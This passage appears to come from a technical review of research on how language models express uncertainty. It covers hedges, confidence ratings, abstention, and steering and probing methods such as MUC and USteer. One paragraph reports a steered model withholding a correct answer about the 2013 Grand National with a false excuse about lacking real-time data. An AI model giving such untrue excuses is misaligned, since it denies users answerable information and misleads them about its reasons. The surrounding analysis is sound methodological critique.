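Two other experiments strengthen the case. In one, the researchers took a highly rated answer and replaced the activation at the line break with one from a different question whose answer had received a low rating. The rating fell, although the prompt was unchanged. Swaps between two highly rated answers did not lower the rating. In the other, they used a short prompt that asked for a single digit and blocked attention between particular tokens. When the final colon could not attend to the line break, the digit changed in about 21% of cases. When it could not attend to the question or the answer, the digit changed in about 10%, no more than in a control condition.

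Most digits stayed the same even in the first case, so there must be other routes. With a longer prompt, cutting the link to the line break made no difference, perhaps because the hundred or so tokens of instructions in between can carry the information. The researchers describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway but not the only one.

In "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth", the hedge comes before the name, so unlike a confidence rating, it cannot depend on a state that forms once the answer is complete. Hedges and ratings could still share an earlier source, and Kumaran and colleagues found that an activation from before the answer predicts both stated confidence and token probability. But their questions were multiple choice, so the model had already seen the right answer among the options. With free answers, the activation just before the answer predicted ratings far less well than the one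 at the line break (R² of about 0.2 compared with 0.75).

An intervention that acts only before the answer might therefore change the hedges without affecting later confidence ratings. It could also lower the ratings indirectly, because a "maybe" added by steering becomes part of the text that the model evaluates. Researchers could separate the two effects by steering the answer, deleting the hedge from it, and then asking for a rating.

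### Readiness to commit

Even if a confidence rating comes from a real evaluation of the answer, it may measure something other than whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tests this with a design borrowed from experiments on animals.

In the first phase, a model answers a question and then rates its confidence in a separate step, without being told about the second phase. In the second phase, it sees the question and its answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to an imaginary user, or abstains, which replaces the answer with "I don't know". Each confidence measure has two AUROCs on the same answers, one for predicting whether the model abstains and one for predicting whether the answer is correct. The difference between the two AUROCs is the *decision–truth gap*.

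The main experiments used four models without extended reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The median gap was +0.13 for ratings on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and +0.02 for calibrated token probabilities. The ratings were also worse at picking out correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.53–0.65 versus 0.62–0.80 for token probabilities.

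Four reasoning models showed the same pattern for ratings, with a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset and a median gap of +0.16. The comparison with token probabilities is less useful for these models because they have often reached an answer before they write the token being measured.

### Truth with a threshold

A positive gap alone doesn't show that the ratings reflect anything besides an estimate of whether the answer is right. Suppose they reflect only that estimate, and an imperfect one, and the model withholds every answer rated below 60.

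| Answer | Rating | Correct? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | Yes | Commit |
| B | 80 | No | Commit |
| C | 50 | Yes | Abstain |
| D | 40 | No | Abstain |

The ratings predict the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The right answer has the higher rating in three of the four pairs of right and wrong answers, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.75. The two AUROCs differ by 0.25 even though the model has no separate signal for commitment.

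The paper answers this with a residual analysis. It uses calibrated token probability as a stand-in for the evidence that an answer is right, and subtracts from each rating the part that token probability predicts. The paper argues that if the ratings were only a noisy version of this evidence, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither the decision nor correctness. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. In the reverse subtraction, the part of token probability that the ratings could not predict still predicted correctness, with an AUROC of 0.69.

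This argument is flawed because noise in a rating can predict a decision based on that rating. For example, the evidence for two answers might be equally strong and justify a rating of 60, but the model mistakenly rates one at 70 and the other at 50. It then commits to the first and withholds the second. The remainders, +10 and −10, predict the decisions perfectly but are unrelated to whether the answers are true. An estimation error that the model acts on is therefore enough to produce the pattern seen in the experiment. The paper's own version of the threshold account allows this case because it applies the threshold to the noisy rating.

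Beyond what token probability captures, the ratings share something with the model's decisions that has little to do with correctness. This extra content is therefore neither further evidence about correctness nor noise that arises only when the model writes the rating down. It could be a readiness to commit, as the paper concludes, or a mistaken estimate of correctness. Either way, the rating predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is correct, so the distinction matters less to users than to anyone trying to fix the problem. Better evidence could correct a mistaken estimate but would not change a separate commitment signal.

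The activations fit both readings. In Gemma 4, a probe on the token after the answer predicted the later decision on whether to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.66 for correctness. At that point, the model had not yet seen any mention of abstaining. At the end of the question, the AUROC for the decision was only 0.68.

The cosine of −0.01 between the decision and correctness directions adds little evidence for this difference. A direction that predicts correctness so poorly is poorly estimated, and estimation error alone pushes the cosine towards zero.

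The answers formed two clusters about three standard deviations apart along the decision direction. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld. This suggests that the decision to withhold an answer is mostly settled by the end of the answer, rather than made later by comparing a graded confidence level with a cut-off. However, some of the separation may come from overfitting, since the probe has thousands of weights and was fitted to 2,000 answers.

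### Moving the decision to abstain

Steering tests whether the state behind the ratings also affects the decision to abstain. In Gemma 4, the researchers took the direction that separates high from low ratings and removed the part it shares with token probability. They added the remainder at the last token of the second-phase prompt, just before the model chose. Steering towards low ratings raised the abstention rate, while steering towards high ratings lowered it by less, perhaps because the rate started at about 15% and had little room to fall. Steering with the part of the token-probability direction that is unrelated to ratings also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision seems to depend on both signals.

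An earlier experiment by Kumaran and colleagues produced a much larger effect. Gemma 3 27B abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. But abstaining was one of the numbered options in the prompt, and they built the steering vector from answers with a large or small gap between the probability of the best option and the probability of abstaining. Such a direction is bound to encode part of the decision to abstain. The result shows that researchers can control abstention through a direction in the activations, but it is weaker evidence that this direction represents confidence.

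The steering did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. With the strongest push towards low confidence, the model answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With the strongest push towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. Correct answers rose from about 20% to 50% of all questions, while the share answered rose by 59.5 percentage points, so about half of the additional answers were correct. Pushing the model towards low confidence would therefore mostly make it withhold answers nearly as likely to be correct as the ones it gives. This limit on steering by a fixed amount follows from the difference between calibration and discrimination.

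Together with the box puzzles, these experiments link refusals to both hedges and confidence ratings. Features chosen for their effect on "might" also change refusals, and so does a direction chosen for its relation to ratings. No experiment here shows a link from hedges to ratings. Such a link might be easy to miss in Qwen3-4B, where nearly all the scores were 5, so a model whose ratings vary would be a better test.

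### When an output is a report of uncertainty

To count as a report of uncertainty, an output should change because the model's internal uncertainty changes, and a listener should be able to infer that uncertainty from it. The "might" in the box puzzles comes closest. It depends on features that are more active when a puzzle is open, and it disappears when those features do. This "might" indicates that the clues leave several boxes possible, which is different from being unsure of a fact. It is still unknown whether the same features cause hedges about half-remembered trivia.

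A refusal is a decision, so it depends on a cut-off as well as on uncertainty. GPT-4o withheld 72.2% of its answers to one set of factual questions when the prompt included a warning to be careful, and 34.6% without it. A listener who doesn't know the cut-off can't tell how unsure the model was. Models also don't move the cut-off sensibly by themselves. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, that a wrong one would cost λ points, and that abstaining would score 0. Answering then pays only when

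confidence ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. Across penalties from 0.1 to 100, the models' abstention hardly changed. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence on a set of very hard exam questions was 67%, but at penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched the ones its own ratings called for only 25.6% of the time. Applying the formula to its ratings automatically would have raised its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09.

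This result is compatible with the finding that ratings predict commitment, because a model can rank its answers consistently and still give far too many of them. That finding rests on AUROC, which measures whether the answers a model withholds are the ones it rated lower, wherever the cut-off lies. Wang and colleagues tested whether the cut-off moves when it should.

Ratings are the hardest case. In Qwen3-4B, a score of 5 was almost no help in judging whether the puzzle was open. In Gemma 3, swapping an internal state changes the rating, so the rating does reflect that state, but the state is only partly related to whether the answer is right.

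In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked four measures of confidence while a user re-asked a question, agreed with the model's answer, or supplied a different one. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed flat, while the probability of the answer's tokens often rose. The probability the model gave to its own answer being true barely changed unless the user argued for a wrong one. Tran concludes that the measures can't all be estimates of a single underlying confidence. They could be, however, if some also had biases, such as a tendency to report lower numbers later in a conversation. Someone who sees only the stated confidence can't tell whether a drop reflects such a bias or greater doubt. Much of the change in stated confidence was also specific to this model.

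The safest approach to fixing overconfidence is to test hedges, refusals and confidence scores separately. A drop in confidently worded errors is not evidence that a model's confidence scores have improved, and a low score does not reliably show whether a hedge reflected the model's internal uncertainty.

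## Steering hedging to match semantic uncertainty

*Mechanistic Uncertainty Calibration* (MUC) makes a model's answers sound more doubtful when its semantic entropy is high but its wording is firm. Ji and colleagues apply it only to answers that a detector flags as likely errors, so the results depend on the detector as well as the steering.

### Detecting likely errors

The detector is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability:

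Pr(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ · SU + w₂ · VU))

SU is semantic uncertainty, measured by semantic entropy, and VU is verbal uncertainty. The numbers b, w₁ and w₂ come from fitting the formula to examples. A hallucination here is any wrong answer that is not a refusal. The table gives the AUROC for each input alone and for both together.

| Model | Dataset | Semantic only | Verbal only | Both |
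| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| | PopQA | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 |
| | PopQA | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
| | PopQA | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

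Verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy together beat semantic entropy alone in all nine cases. The gain ranges from 0.005 for Llama on TriviaQA to 0.22 for Qwen on PopQA, with a median of 0.045. The median gain over the better single input is only 0.015. For Qwen on PopQA, verbal uncertainty alone does as well as both together.

Ji and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between semantic and verbal uncertainty predicts errors better than semantic uncertainty alone. But the regression can fit weights of either sign, so its higher AUROC shows only that verbal uncertainty adds some information. If a mismatch predicted errors, the weight on semantic uncertainty (w₁) would be positive and the weight on verbal uncertainty (w₂) would be negative.

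On PopQA, verbal uncertainty may help detect hallucinations mostly by indicating whether the model refused, since a refusal by definition isn't a hallucination. Before steering, Qwen refused 37.1% of the PopQA questions, answered 18.1% correctly and got 44.8% wrong, so refusals made up 67% of the cases that were not hallucinations. Suppose a detector could recognise refusals but could not tell right answers from wrong ones. If it compared each hallucination with each non-hallucination, it would rank 67% of the pairs correctly and the rest at random, for an AUROC of about 0.84. Verbal uncertainty scored 0.757, so it could have done this well without any information about which answers were wrong.

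Refusals can't explain the result on TriviaQA, where Qwen refused only 3.5% of questions. Recognising refusals alone would give an AUROC of 0.53, but verbal uncertainty reached 0.728. The model probably hedges or declines more often on questions it tends to get wrong. High verbal uncertainty would then be the sign of a likely error, whereas a mismatch means low verbal uncertainty despite high semantic uncertainty.

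Another version of the detector, tested on Llama, suggests that the relation reverses between datasets. Its verbal uncertainty probe had an AUROC of 0.685 on TriviaQA and 0.360 on PopQA. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards, so high readings were linked to more errors on one dataset and fewer on the other. To test the mismatch claim directly, researchers could leave out refusals and use the difference between verbal and semantic uncertainty as the detector's only input.

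### Probes instead of samples

Computing semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers to every question and using another model to group them by meaning. Ji and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes to predict both verbal and semantic uncertainty from the activations at the last token of the question. The probes can flag a likely error before the model starts answering.

For Llama, switching to probes lowered the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.735 on TriviaQA, from 0.660 to 0.572 on NQ-Open, and from 0.757 to 0.748 on PopQA. The probes still did better than an earlier method that predicts only semantic entropy, which scored 0.669, 0.541 and 0.702. On NQ-Open, neither method did much better than chance (0.5).

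The paper describes the two versions' accuracy as similar, but accuracy is a poor measure here because most answers are not hallucinations. In the paper's breakdown of Llama's answers, 20.3% were hallucinations on TriviaQA, 28.3% on NQ-Open and 17.2% on PopQA. With that mix, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 79.7%, 71.7% and 82.8% of the time, compared with 80.1%, 71.3% and 81.0% for the probes.

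A probe's main advantage may be that it can be read before the model starts to answer. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters to predict whether each model would answer 500 TriviaQA questions correctly. In the five larger models, the average probability of the answer's tokens was a better predictor than the best probe. For Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for token probability and 0.671 for the probe. The paper's text and table disagree about the size of some of these gaps, but not about which method was better. Token probability is available only after the model has started to answer, whereas a probe read just before Qwen's first word had an AUROC of 0.630.

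### From a gap to a push

MUC has five steps:

1. Sample ten answers, calculate their semantic entropy, and divide it by its maximum, ln 10.
2. Have the judge model score the wording of sampled answers, and average the scores to get the verbal uncertainty.
3. Run the detector. If it does not flag the answer as a likely error, keep the answer.
4. Otherwise, subtract the verbal uncertainty from the normalised semantic entropy. Replace a negative result with zero, and a result above a fixed cap with the cap.
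5. Generate the answer again, adding the VUF multiplied by this number to the activations at every token in the chosen layers.

The strength and the push are

α(x) = clip(SE(x) / ln N − VU(x), 0, α_max)

h ← h + α(x) · r

where x is the question, SE its semantic entropy, N the number of samples, r the VUF for that layer, and "clip" the rounding to zero or to the cap in step 4.

Suppose five of ten answers name Bournemouth as England's 29th largest city, three name Norwich and two name Swindon. The semantic entropy is 1.03, or 0.45 after normalising. If the wording is mostly firm, with a verbal uncertainty of 0.10, the gap is 0.35. The table compares this case with three others. The numbers for all four cases are invented, but the caps are those Ji and colleagues chose for two of their models.

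| Case | Semantic | Verbal | Gap | Llama 3.1 8B (cap 1.0) | Mistral 7B (cap 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three cities, mostly firm | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Ten different answers, all firm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ten refusals | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same answer ten times, hedged | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show that MUC only adds hedging. It rightly leaves refusals unchanged, but it also can't remove a needless hedge from an answer that the model gives every time.

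The formula also does not guarantee that the two uncertainties will match after steering. The gap is a difference between two scores from 0 to 1, while α is a distance in activation space. A gap of 0.35 leads to a push of 0.35, but that push may not raise verbal uncertainty by 0.35. Choosing α to close the gap would require measuring how verbal uncertainty responds to pushes of different sizes in each model.

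The published caps do not fit the formula either. Normalised semantic entropy is at most 1 and verbal uncertainty is at least 0, so the gap never exceeds 1. Under the formula, a cap of 1 or more therefore has no effect, which covers the caps of 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.0 for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Qwen's confident errors on TriviaQA kept falling as its cap rose from 1 to 3 to 5. The experiments must have scaled the gap in some way, perhaps by multiplying it by the cap, but the paper does not explain how.

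### Fewer confident errors

The next table shows each model's results as percentages of all questions, averaged over the three datasets. Before steering, Ji and colleagues count every wrong answer as confident, because these models rarely hedged without refusing. After steering, they count a wrong answer as confident only if its verbal uncertainty is below a threshold.

| Model | Confident errors | Correct | Refused |
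| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident errors fell by 31%, 38%, 28% and 21% in relative terms, which averages to the paper's headline figure of about 30%. The models still gave confident wrong answers to between 22% and 35% of the questions. Some of these are probably errors that a model makes every time, which have zero semantic entropy and therefore get no steering.

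Verbal and semantic uncertainty also matched better after steering. Their average correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.28 to 0.60 in Mistral, but only from 0.32 to 0.39 in Qwen. This is close to what the method is designed to do, since it adds hedging where semantic entropy exceeds verbal uncertainty. The higher correlation doesn't show that readers could better tell right answers from wrong ones. Testing that would require comparing the AUROC of verbal uncertainty before and after steering.

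### Hedged or withheld

Ji and colleagues present MUC as a way to put "nuanced uncertainty" into the answer, in contrast to methods that make a model decline whenever it is unsure. We can check this by splitting the fall in confident errors into two parts. The first is the fall in all wrong answers, hedged or not, which counts the wrong answers the model stopped giving. The second is the wrong answers it still gives but now hedges.

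| Model | Fall in confident errors | No longer given | Now hedged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1 points | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.8 points | 11.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.5 points | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.2 points | 2.7 | 3.5 |

In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, about two-thirds of the improvement came from a drop in wrong answers, which seem to have become refusals. The smaller Llama's refusals rose by 8.8 points, which equals the combined fall in wrong answers (6.7) and right answers (2.1). In Qwen and the larger Llama, hedging accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement.

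The split depends even more on the dataset. Answers that the model stopped giving accounted for 15–49% of the fall in confident errors on TriviaQA, depending on the model, and 46–87% on PopQA. In the extreme case, Mistral's confident errors on PopQA fell by 31.5 points, of which 25.7 were answers it stopped giving, and its refusal rate rose from 15.4% to 43.6%.

This pattern might be what a user wants, since PopQA asks about many obscure people and works, and Ji and colleagues argue that a model should hedge near the limit of its knowledge and say "I don't know" well beyond it. But the pattern would also appear if the VUF mainly separated answering from declining and the gaps on PopQA were large enough to make the model decline more questions.

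Stronger steering does not always mean more refusals. With Qwen's cap at 5, confident errors on TriviaQA fell by 19.3 points, and for 14.3 of those points, the model still answered but hedged. Correct answers fell only from 58.6% to 57.9%. This is the best evidence that MUC can add hedges without withholding many answers.

The average verbal uncertainty of incorrect responses rose in every model after steering, but this figure doesn't separate hedging from refusing. The average probably includes refusals, because Qwen's incorrect responses on PopQA averaged 0.69 before steering even though the paper counted all of its wrong answers as confident. When Mistral's average on PopQA rose from 0.30 to 0.64, most of the increase may have come from extra refusals.

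### The price in correct answers

The share of correct answers fell in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 3.0 points. However, steering removed about three wrong answers for every right one in Llama 3.1 8B, about six in Mistral and Qwen, and just over two in Llama 3.1 70B. In Llama 3.1 8B, right answers outnumbered wrong ones by about three to two before steering, so withholding answers at random would have removed more right answers than wrong ones.

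Steering can make the model withhold a correct answer, as it did on a question about which horse won the 2013 Grand National. The question had high semantic entropy because the model's answers differed on details such as the jockey, not on the winner. After steering, the model replied that it couldn't name the horse because it had no "real-time data access", which was a false excuse for a race that had already taken place.

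Steering also removes some correct answers, which Ji and colleagues attribute to noise in semantic entropy. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the correct answers that steering removed had an average semantic entropy of 1.98, compared with 0.43 for those that remained. But noise need not explain all of these losses. A model guessing among several answers will sometimes guess right, and if it reports its uncertainty honestly, it will hedge that answer too. Yona and colleagues prefer hedging to declining to answer because a hedge still gives the reader the answer.

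MUC also takes a lot of computation. Besides the extra samples, it needs scores from a judge model with 70 billion parameters. That judge was also one of the models tested, and it answered 64.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Anyone who can run the judge on every question might therefore get better results by using the judge's answers instead of the smaller model's.

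Predicting both uncertainties with probes avoids this expense but gives up much of the benefit.

| Confident errors, Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 23.3% | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| MUC with calculated uncertainties | 19.0% | 26.2% | 21.6% |
| MUC with predicted uncertainties | 22.3% | 28.5% | 29.7% |

The paper calls the version with probes "somewhat worse but comparable". That is fair for NQ-Open, where it kept 84% of the improvement, but it kept only about a quarter on TriviaQA and a third on PopQA. A closer match between verbal and semantic uncertainty also doesn't necessarily mean fewer confident errors. On TriviaQA, the correlation between the two rose to 0.86 with the probes, compared with 0.63 with calculated values, but confident errors barely fell with the probes.

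Ji and colleagues did not compare MUC with simpler ways of adding a hedge. One would be to put "I'm not sure, but" in front of every answer that the detector flags. This would hedge all the flagged errors without removing any correct answers, although the wording would be the same for slight and serious doubt. Another would be to tell the model to hedge when it is unsure, as they did in their prompt for measuring verbal uncertainty. Without these comparisons, it is hard to say how much the steering adds beyond the detector.

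### What a random push achieves

Some of the improvement doesn't depend on the VUF. The random vectors that Ji and colleagues used as a control also reduced Llama's confident errors on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Fall with random vectors | Fall with the VUF | Random as a share of the VUF's effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 3.2 points | 4.3 points | 74% |
| NQ-Open | 5.0 points | 14.0 points | 36% |
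| PopQA | 4.9 points | 12.1 points | 40% |

On TriviaQA, the VUF's advantage is only 1.1 points, or about 11 of the 1,000 test questions, which could be due to chance. The VUF is clearly better on the other two datasets.

Adding a random vector probably helps because the detector applies it to flagged answers, which are wrong more often than average. The model's uncertainty about them is also often high, so a small disturbance can change the output. A wrong answer may then become a refusal or a right answer, and if it becomes a different wrong answer, accuracy doesn't change. The results for random vectors don't include the rates of correct answers and refusals, so we can't tell which of these happened. A useful further control would have the model answer the flagged questions again without an added vector, to measure the effect of a second attempt.

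### Changing the wording, not the knowledge

Steering adds the same VUF vector for every question and varies only its strength, so it can't supply a fact that the model lacks. Correct answers became less common in every case, which suggests that steering also didn't help the model use what it already knew, for example by making it more careful. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not necessarily correct hallucinated answers.

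Roy and colleagues tried to change the answers themselves. For each of their seven models, they computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between questions the model answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. They added this direction to the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the answer, with strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. The share of wrong answers that became right was 0% in all 42 combinations of model and strength.

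They suggest two explanations. The direction may be readable and accompany errors without causing them, or one push at one layer and token may be too limited, and a broader intervention might work.

Steering corrected none of the roughly 2,400 wrong answers the seven models gave, which suggests a problem with the intervention. If the researchers steered every wrong answer at all six strengths, they generated over 14,000 new answers without a single correct one. Steering that noticeably changed the answers should have produced a few correct ones by luck. Perhaps most of the interventions were too weak to change the answer, or so strong that they ruined the text. Counting how many answers changed would help distinguish these cases. The experiment is good evidence that this particular intervention doesn't correct errors, but weak evidence that no intervention along such a direction could.

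### Steering towards confidence

*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to MUC. Its method, USteer, steers a model towards higher confidence when it is uncertain, to try to make its answers more accurate.

USteer has no fixed direction. At each step of writing, it takes the activation in one of the upper layers and applies the model's final output stage to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This gives a provisional next token. Each token has its own weight vector in the output stage, and USteer measures confidence by how closely the activation lines up with the vector for the provisional token:

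g(z) = (w · z)² / ‖z‖²

Here z is the normalised activation and w is the token's weight vector. USteer then calculates the gradient of g, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises g fastest, and takes one step of length α along it.

In a two-dimensional example that ignores the normalisation, let z = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, 0), so the score is 0.6² / 1 = 0.36. The gradient points along (0.8, −0.6), so a step of length 0.5 leads to (1.0, 0.5), where the score is 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. The activation is now more closely aligned with the token that already ranked highest.

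The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with USteer for two small models on two sets of commonsense questions and two sets of math problems.

| Dataset | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.9 → 54.1 | 77.7 → 79.2 |
| StrategyQA | 58.5 → 63.3 | 68.6 → 70.7 |
| GSM8K | 34.2 → 36.2 | 79.9 → 81.0 |
| AQuA | 37.8 → 39.4 | 54.7 → 55.1 |

Accuracy rose in all eight cases, which is encouraging, but some gains are tiny. Qwen's improvements amount to one question out of 254 on AQuA and five out of 229 on StrategyQA. Liu and colleagues also tuned the steering strength separately for each dataset. USteer takes much less compute than MUC, since it needs no extra samples and slowed the models down by only 2–6%.

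The gains were largest where the model was least confident. For Llama, accuracy rose by 2.6 points over all questions, 6.7 points in the least confident quarter, and 14.4 points in the least confident 5%. USteer corrected some answers of the kind that MUC would hedge or withhold.

These results also make it less likely that the zero found by Roy and colleagues holds for steering in general. Liu and colleagues compared USteer with inference-time intervention, an older method that adds a fixed truthfulness direction to selected attention heads at every step. The older method raised Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 50.9% to 54.5%, slightly more than USteer did, but it had no effect or a slightly negative one in three of the eight cases. A fixed direction can evidently correct some errors when researchers apply it more broadly.

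The type of task may also matter. In a reasoning problem, a model often has all the facts it needs but makes a mistake while working through them, so steering that makes each step more reliable can help. With trivia, the model may not have learned the answer, and raising its confidence will not help.

USteer could also make the remaining errors harder to detect from the model's activations. Liu and colleagues warn that it may reinforce mistakes the model already makes confidently. With USteer, Llama still got 37% of the StrategyQA questions wrong, and its internal confidence had risen on those too. Anyone combining USteer with MUC would therefore have to measure the model's uncertainty before applying USteer, and base the hedges on that measurement.

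## Steering confidence scores to match expected accuracy

MUC sets its steering strength without measuring how much a given strength changes the model's wording. Miao and Ungar measured this effect for stated confidence, so they can choose a strength that should produce a particular confidence score. They aim for a score equal to the model's chance of answering the question correctly.

### A target, a curve and a push

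The first stage estimates the target, and the second finds the push that should reach it.

1. Run the model on the question with the answer-only prompt, and apply the linear accuracy probe to the activation at the last token.
2. Correct the probe's output with *isotonic regression*, which fits a curve that never falls to a set of validation questions. If the model got 45% of the validation questions with a probe output of 60% right, the target for such questions becomes 45%.
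3. On the validation questions, steer stated confidence at 41 strengths from −2 to +2, and record the average rating at each one.
4. Use this curve in reverse to find the strength whose average rating equals the target.
5. Run the model again with the rate-only prompt, steering at that strength, and record the number it states.

Fitting the two curves is a one-off job for each model. Rating and solving in separate runs avoids reasoning contamination.

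We can apply steps 4 and 5 to the published average ratings for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The average was 18.2 at a strength of −0.75, 29.3 at −0.5, 45.3 without steering, 55.1 at +0.25 and 71.4 at +0.5. A target of 25% falls between the first two averages, so it needs a strength of about −0.6. A target of 60% needs about +0.33. Unlike MUC, this method can also make an underconfident model sound more certain.

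The steering strength depends only on the target, not on the rating the model would have given without steering. Two questions with a target of 25% are both steered at −0.6, even if the model would have rated one at 90 and the other at 30. The curve is right for the average question, so these two will probably end up on either side of 25.

The next table gives the results on MATH in percentage points. SteerConf is an earlier method that prompts the model for a rating several times, with instructions ranging from cautious to confident, and combines the ratings. The last column is the average distance between a question's rating and the model's accuracy on it.

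| Model | ECE, no steering | ECE, SteerConf | ECE, steered | Reduction from steering | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 times | 20.2 → 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 | 10.6 times | 40.0 → 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 | 3.4 times | 36.9 → 11.8 |

Miao and Ungar write that steering improved calibration by 4–7 times, but the ratios in their own table run from 3.4 to 10.6.

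The average error fell by less than the ECE in every model, and only by about half in Llama. ECE compares averages within a bin, so a rating that is 20 points too high cancels one that is 20 points too low, but both count toward the average error. After steering, the typical rating was still 9 to 12 points off.

Each rating in these results is also an average over 50 runs. If the model stated 0 in half the runs and 80 in the other half, it would count as perfectly calibrated on a question it gets right 40% of the time, but someone who asked once would see either 0 or 80. The results show that steering brings the average rating close to the model's accuracy, but they don't show that a single rating is trustworthy.

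### What steering adds to the probe

An obvious objection is that the system could skip the steering and print the calibrated accuracy estimate from step 2 next to the answer. Steps 3 to 5 make the model repeat that estimate, and the curve and the randomness of the reply add some error. Miao and Ungar don't report the probe's ECE, but I expect it to be at least as good as the steered rating's.

Reading a probe directly does work elsewhere. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* studies an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Forecasts that the model gave a 93% chance of being right were right 70% of the time. Without any steering, a probe on the model's activations had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Their AUROCs were almost the same (0.756 and 0.758), so the probe was no better at picking out the wrong forecasts. In GLM-4.5-Air,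 a larger general-purpose model, the probe was better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.783 versus 0.691 and an ECE of 0.102 versus 0.255.

The steered rating could predict accuracy better than the probe if the model's own confidence contains information the probe missed. Steering shifts the activations by the same amount for all questions with the same target, so the stated number still partly reflects that confidence. In these models it probably adds little, since the directions for stated confidence predicted almost none of the variation in accuracy. A simple regression on the probe's output and the unsteered rating could also combine the two without changing the activations.

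A better reply is that changing the internal state behind the rating could also change what the model does next. A rating from outside software leaves the model as confident as before, so the model may still defend a bad answer or act on it. Kumaran and colleagues found some evidence for this when they steered Gemma 3 27B along a confidence direction and changed how often it withheld its answers. But Miao and Ungar's current method can't have this benefit, because the steered run produces only a rating, which isn't passed to the run that solves the problem.

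An experiment could test whether steering is necessary by giving a model the probe's number in three ways. One version would show the number only to the user, another would insert it into the model's text after "Confidence:", and a third would steer the model until it wrote the number itself. The model would then choose whether to commit to its answer, withhold it or look up the answer, and would earn points for good choices. If inserting the number works as well as steering, steering is unnecessary. An easier first step would be to add a row for the probe alone to the results table.

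### The components that write the rating

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the parts of the model that make its confidence rating too high, rather than estimating what the rating should be. The researchers tested Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B on PopQA, NQ-Open and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence.

The researchers kept only the questions the model had got wrong and applied *truth injection*, which replaces the model's wrong answer with the correct one and measures how its confidence changes. Sometimes confidence rises, which suggests that the model recognises the correct answer. In other cases it drops, which means the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one. The researchers used only the cases where confidence dropped to look for the source of the overconfidence.

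The stated number is hard to trace through a network because it changes in jumps, so the researchers used a *logit difference* instead. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference compares the logits of tokens that express high confidence with those of tokens that express low confidence. It changes smoothly and registers shifts too small to alter the stated number.

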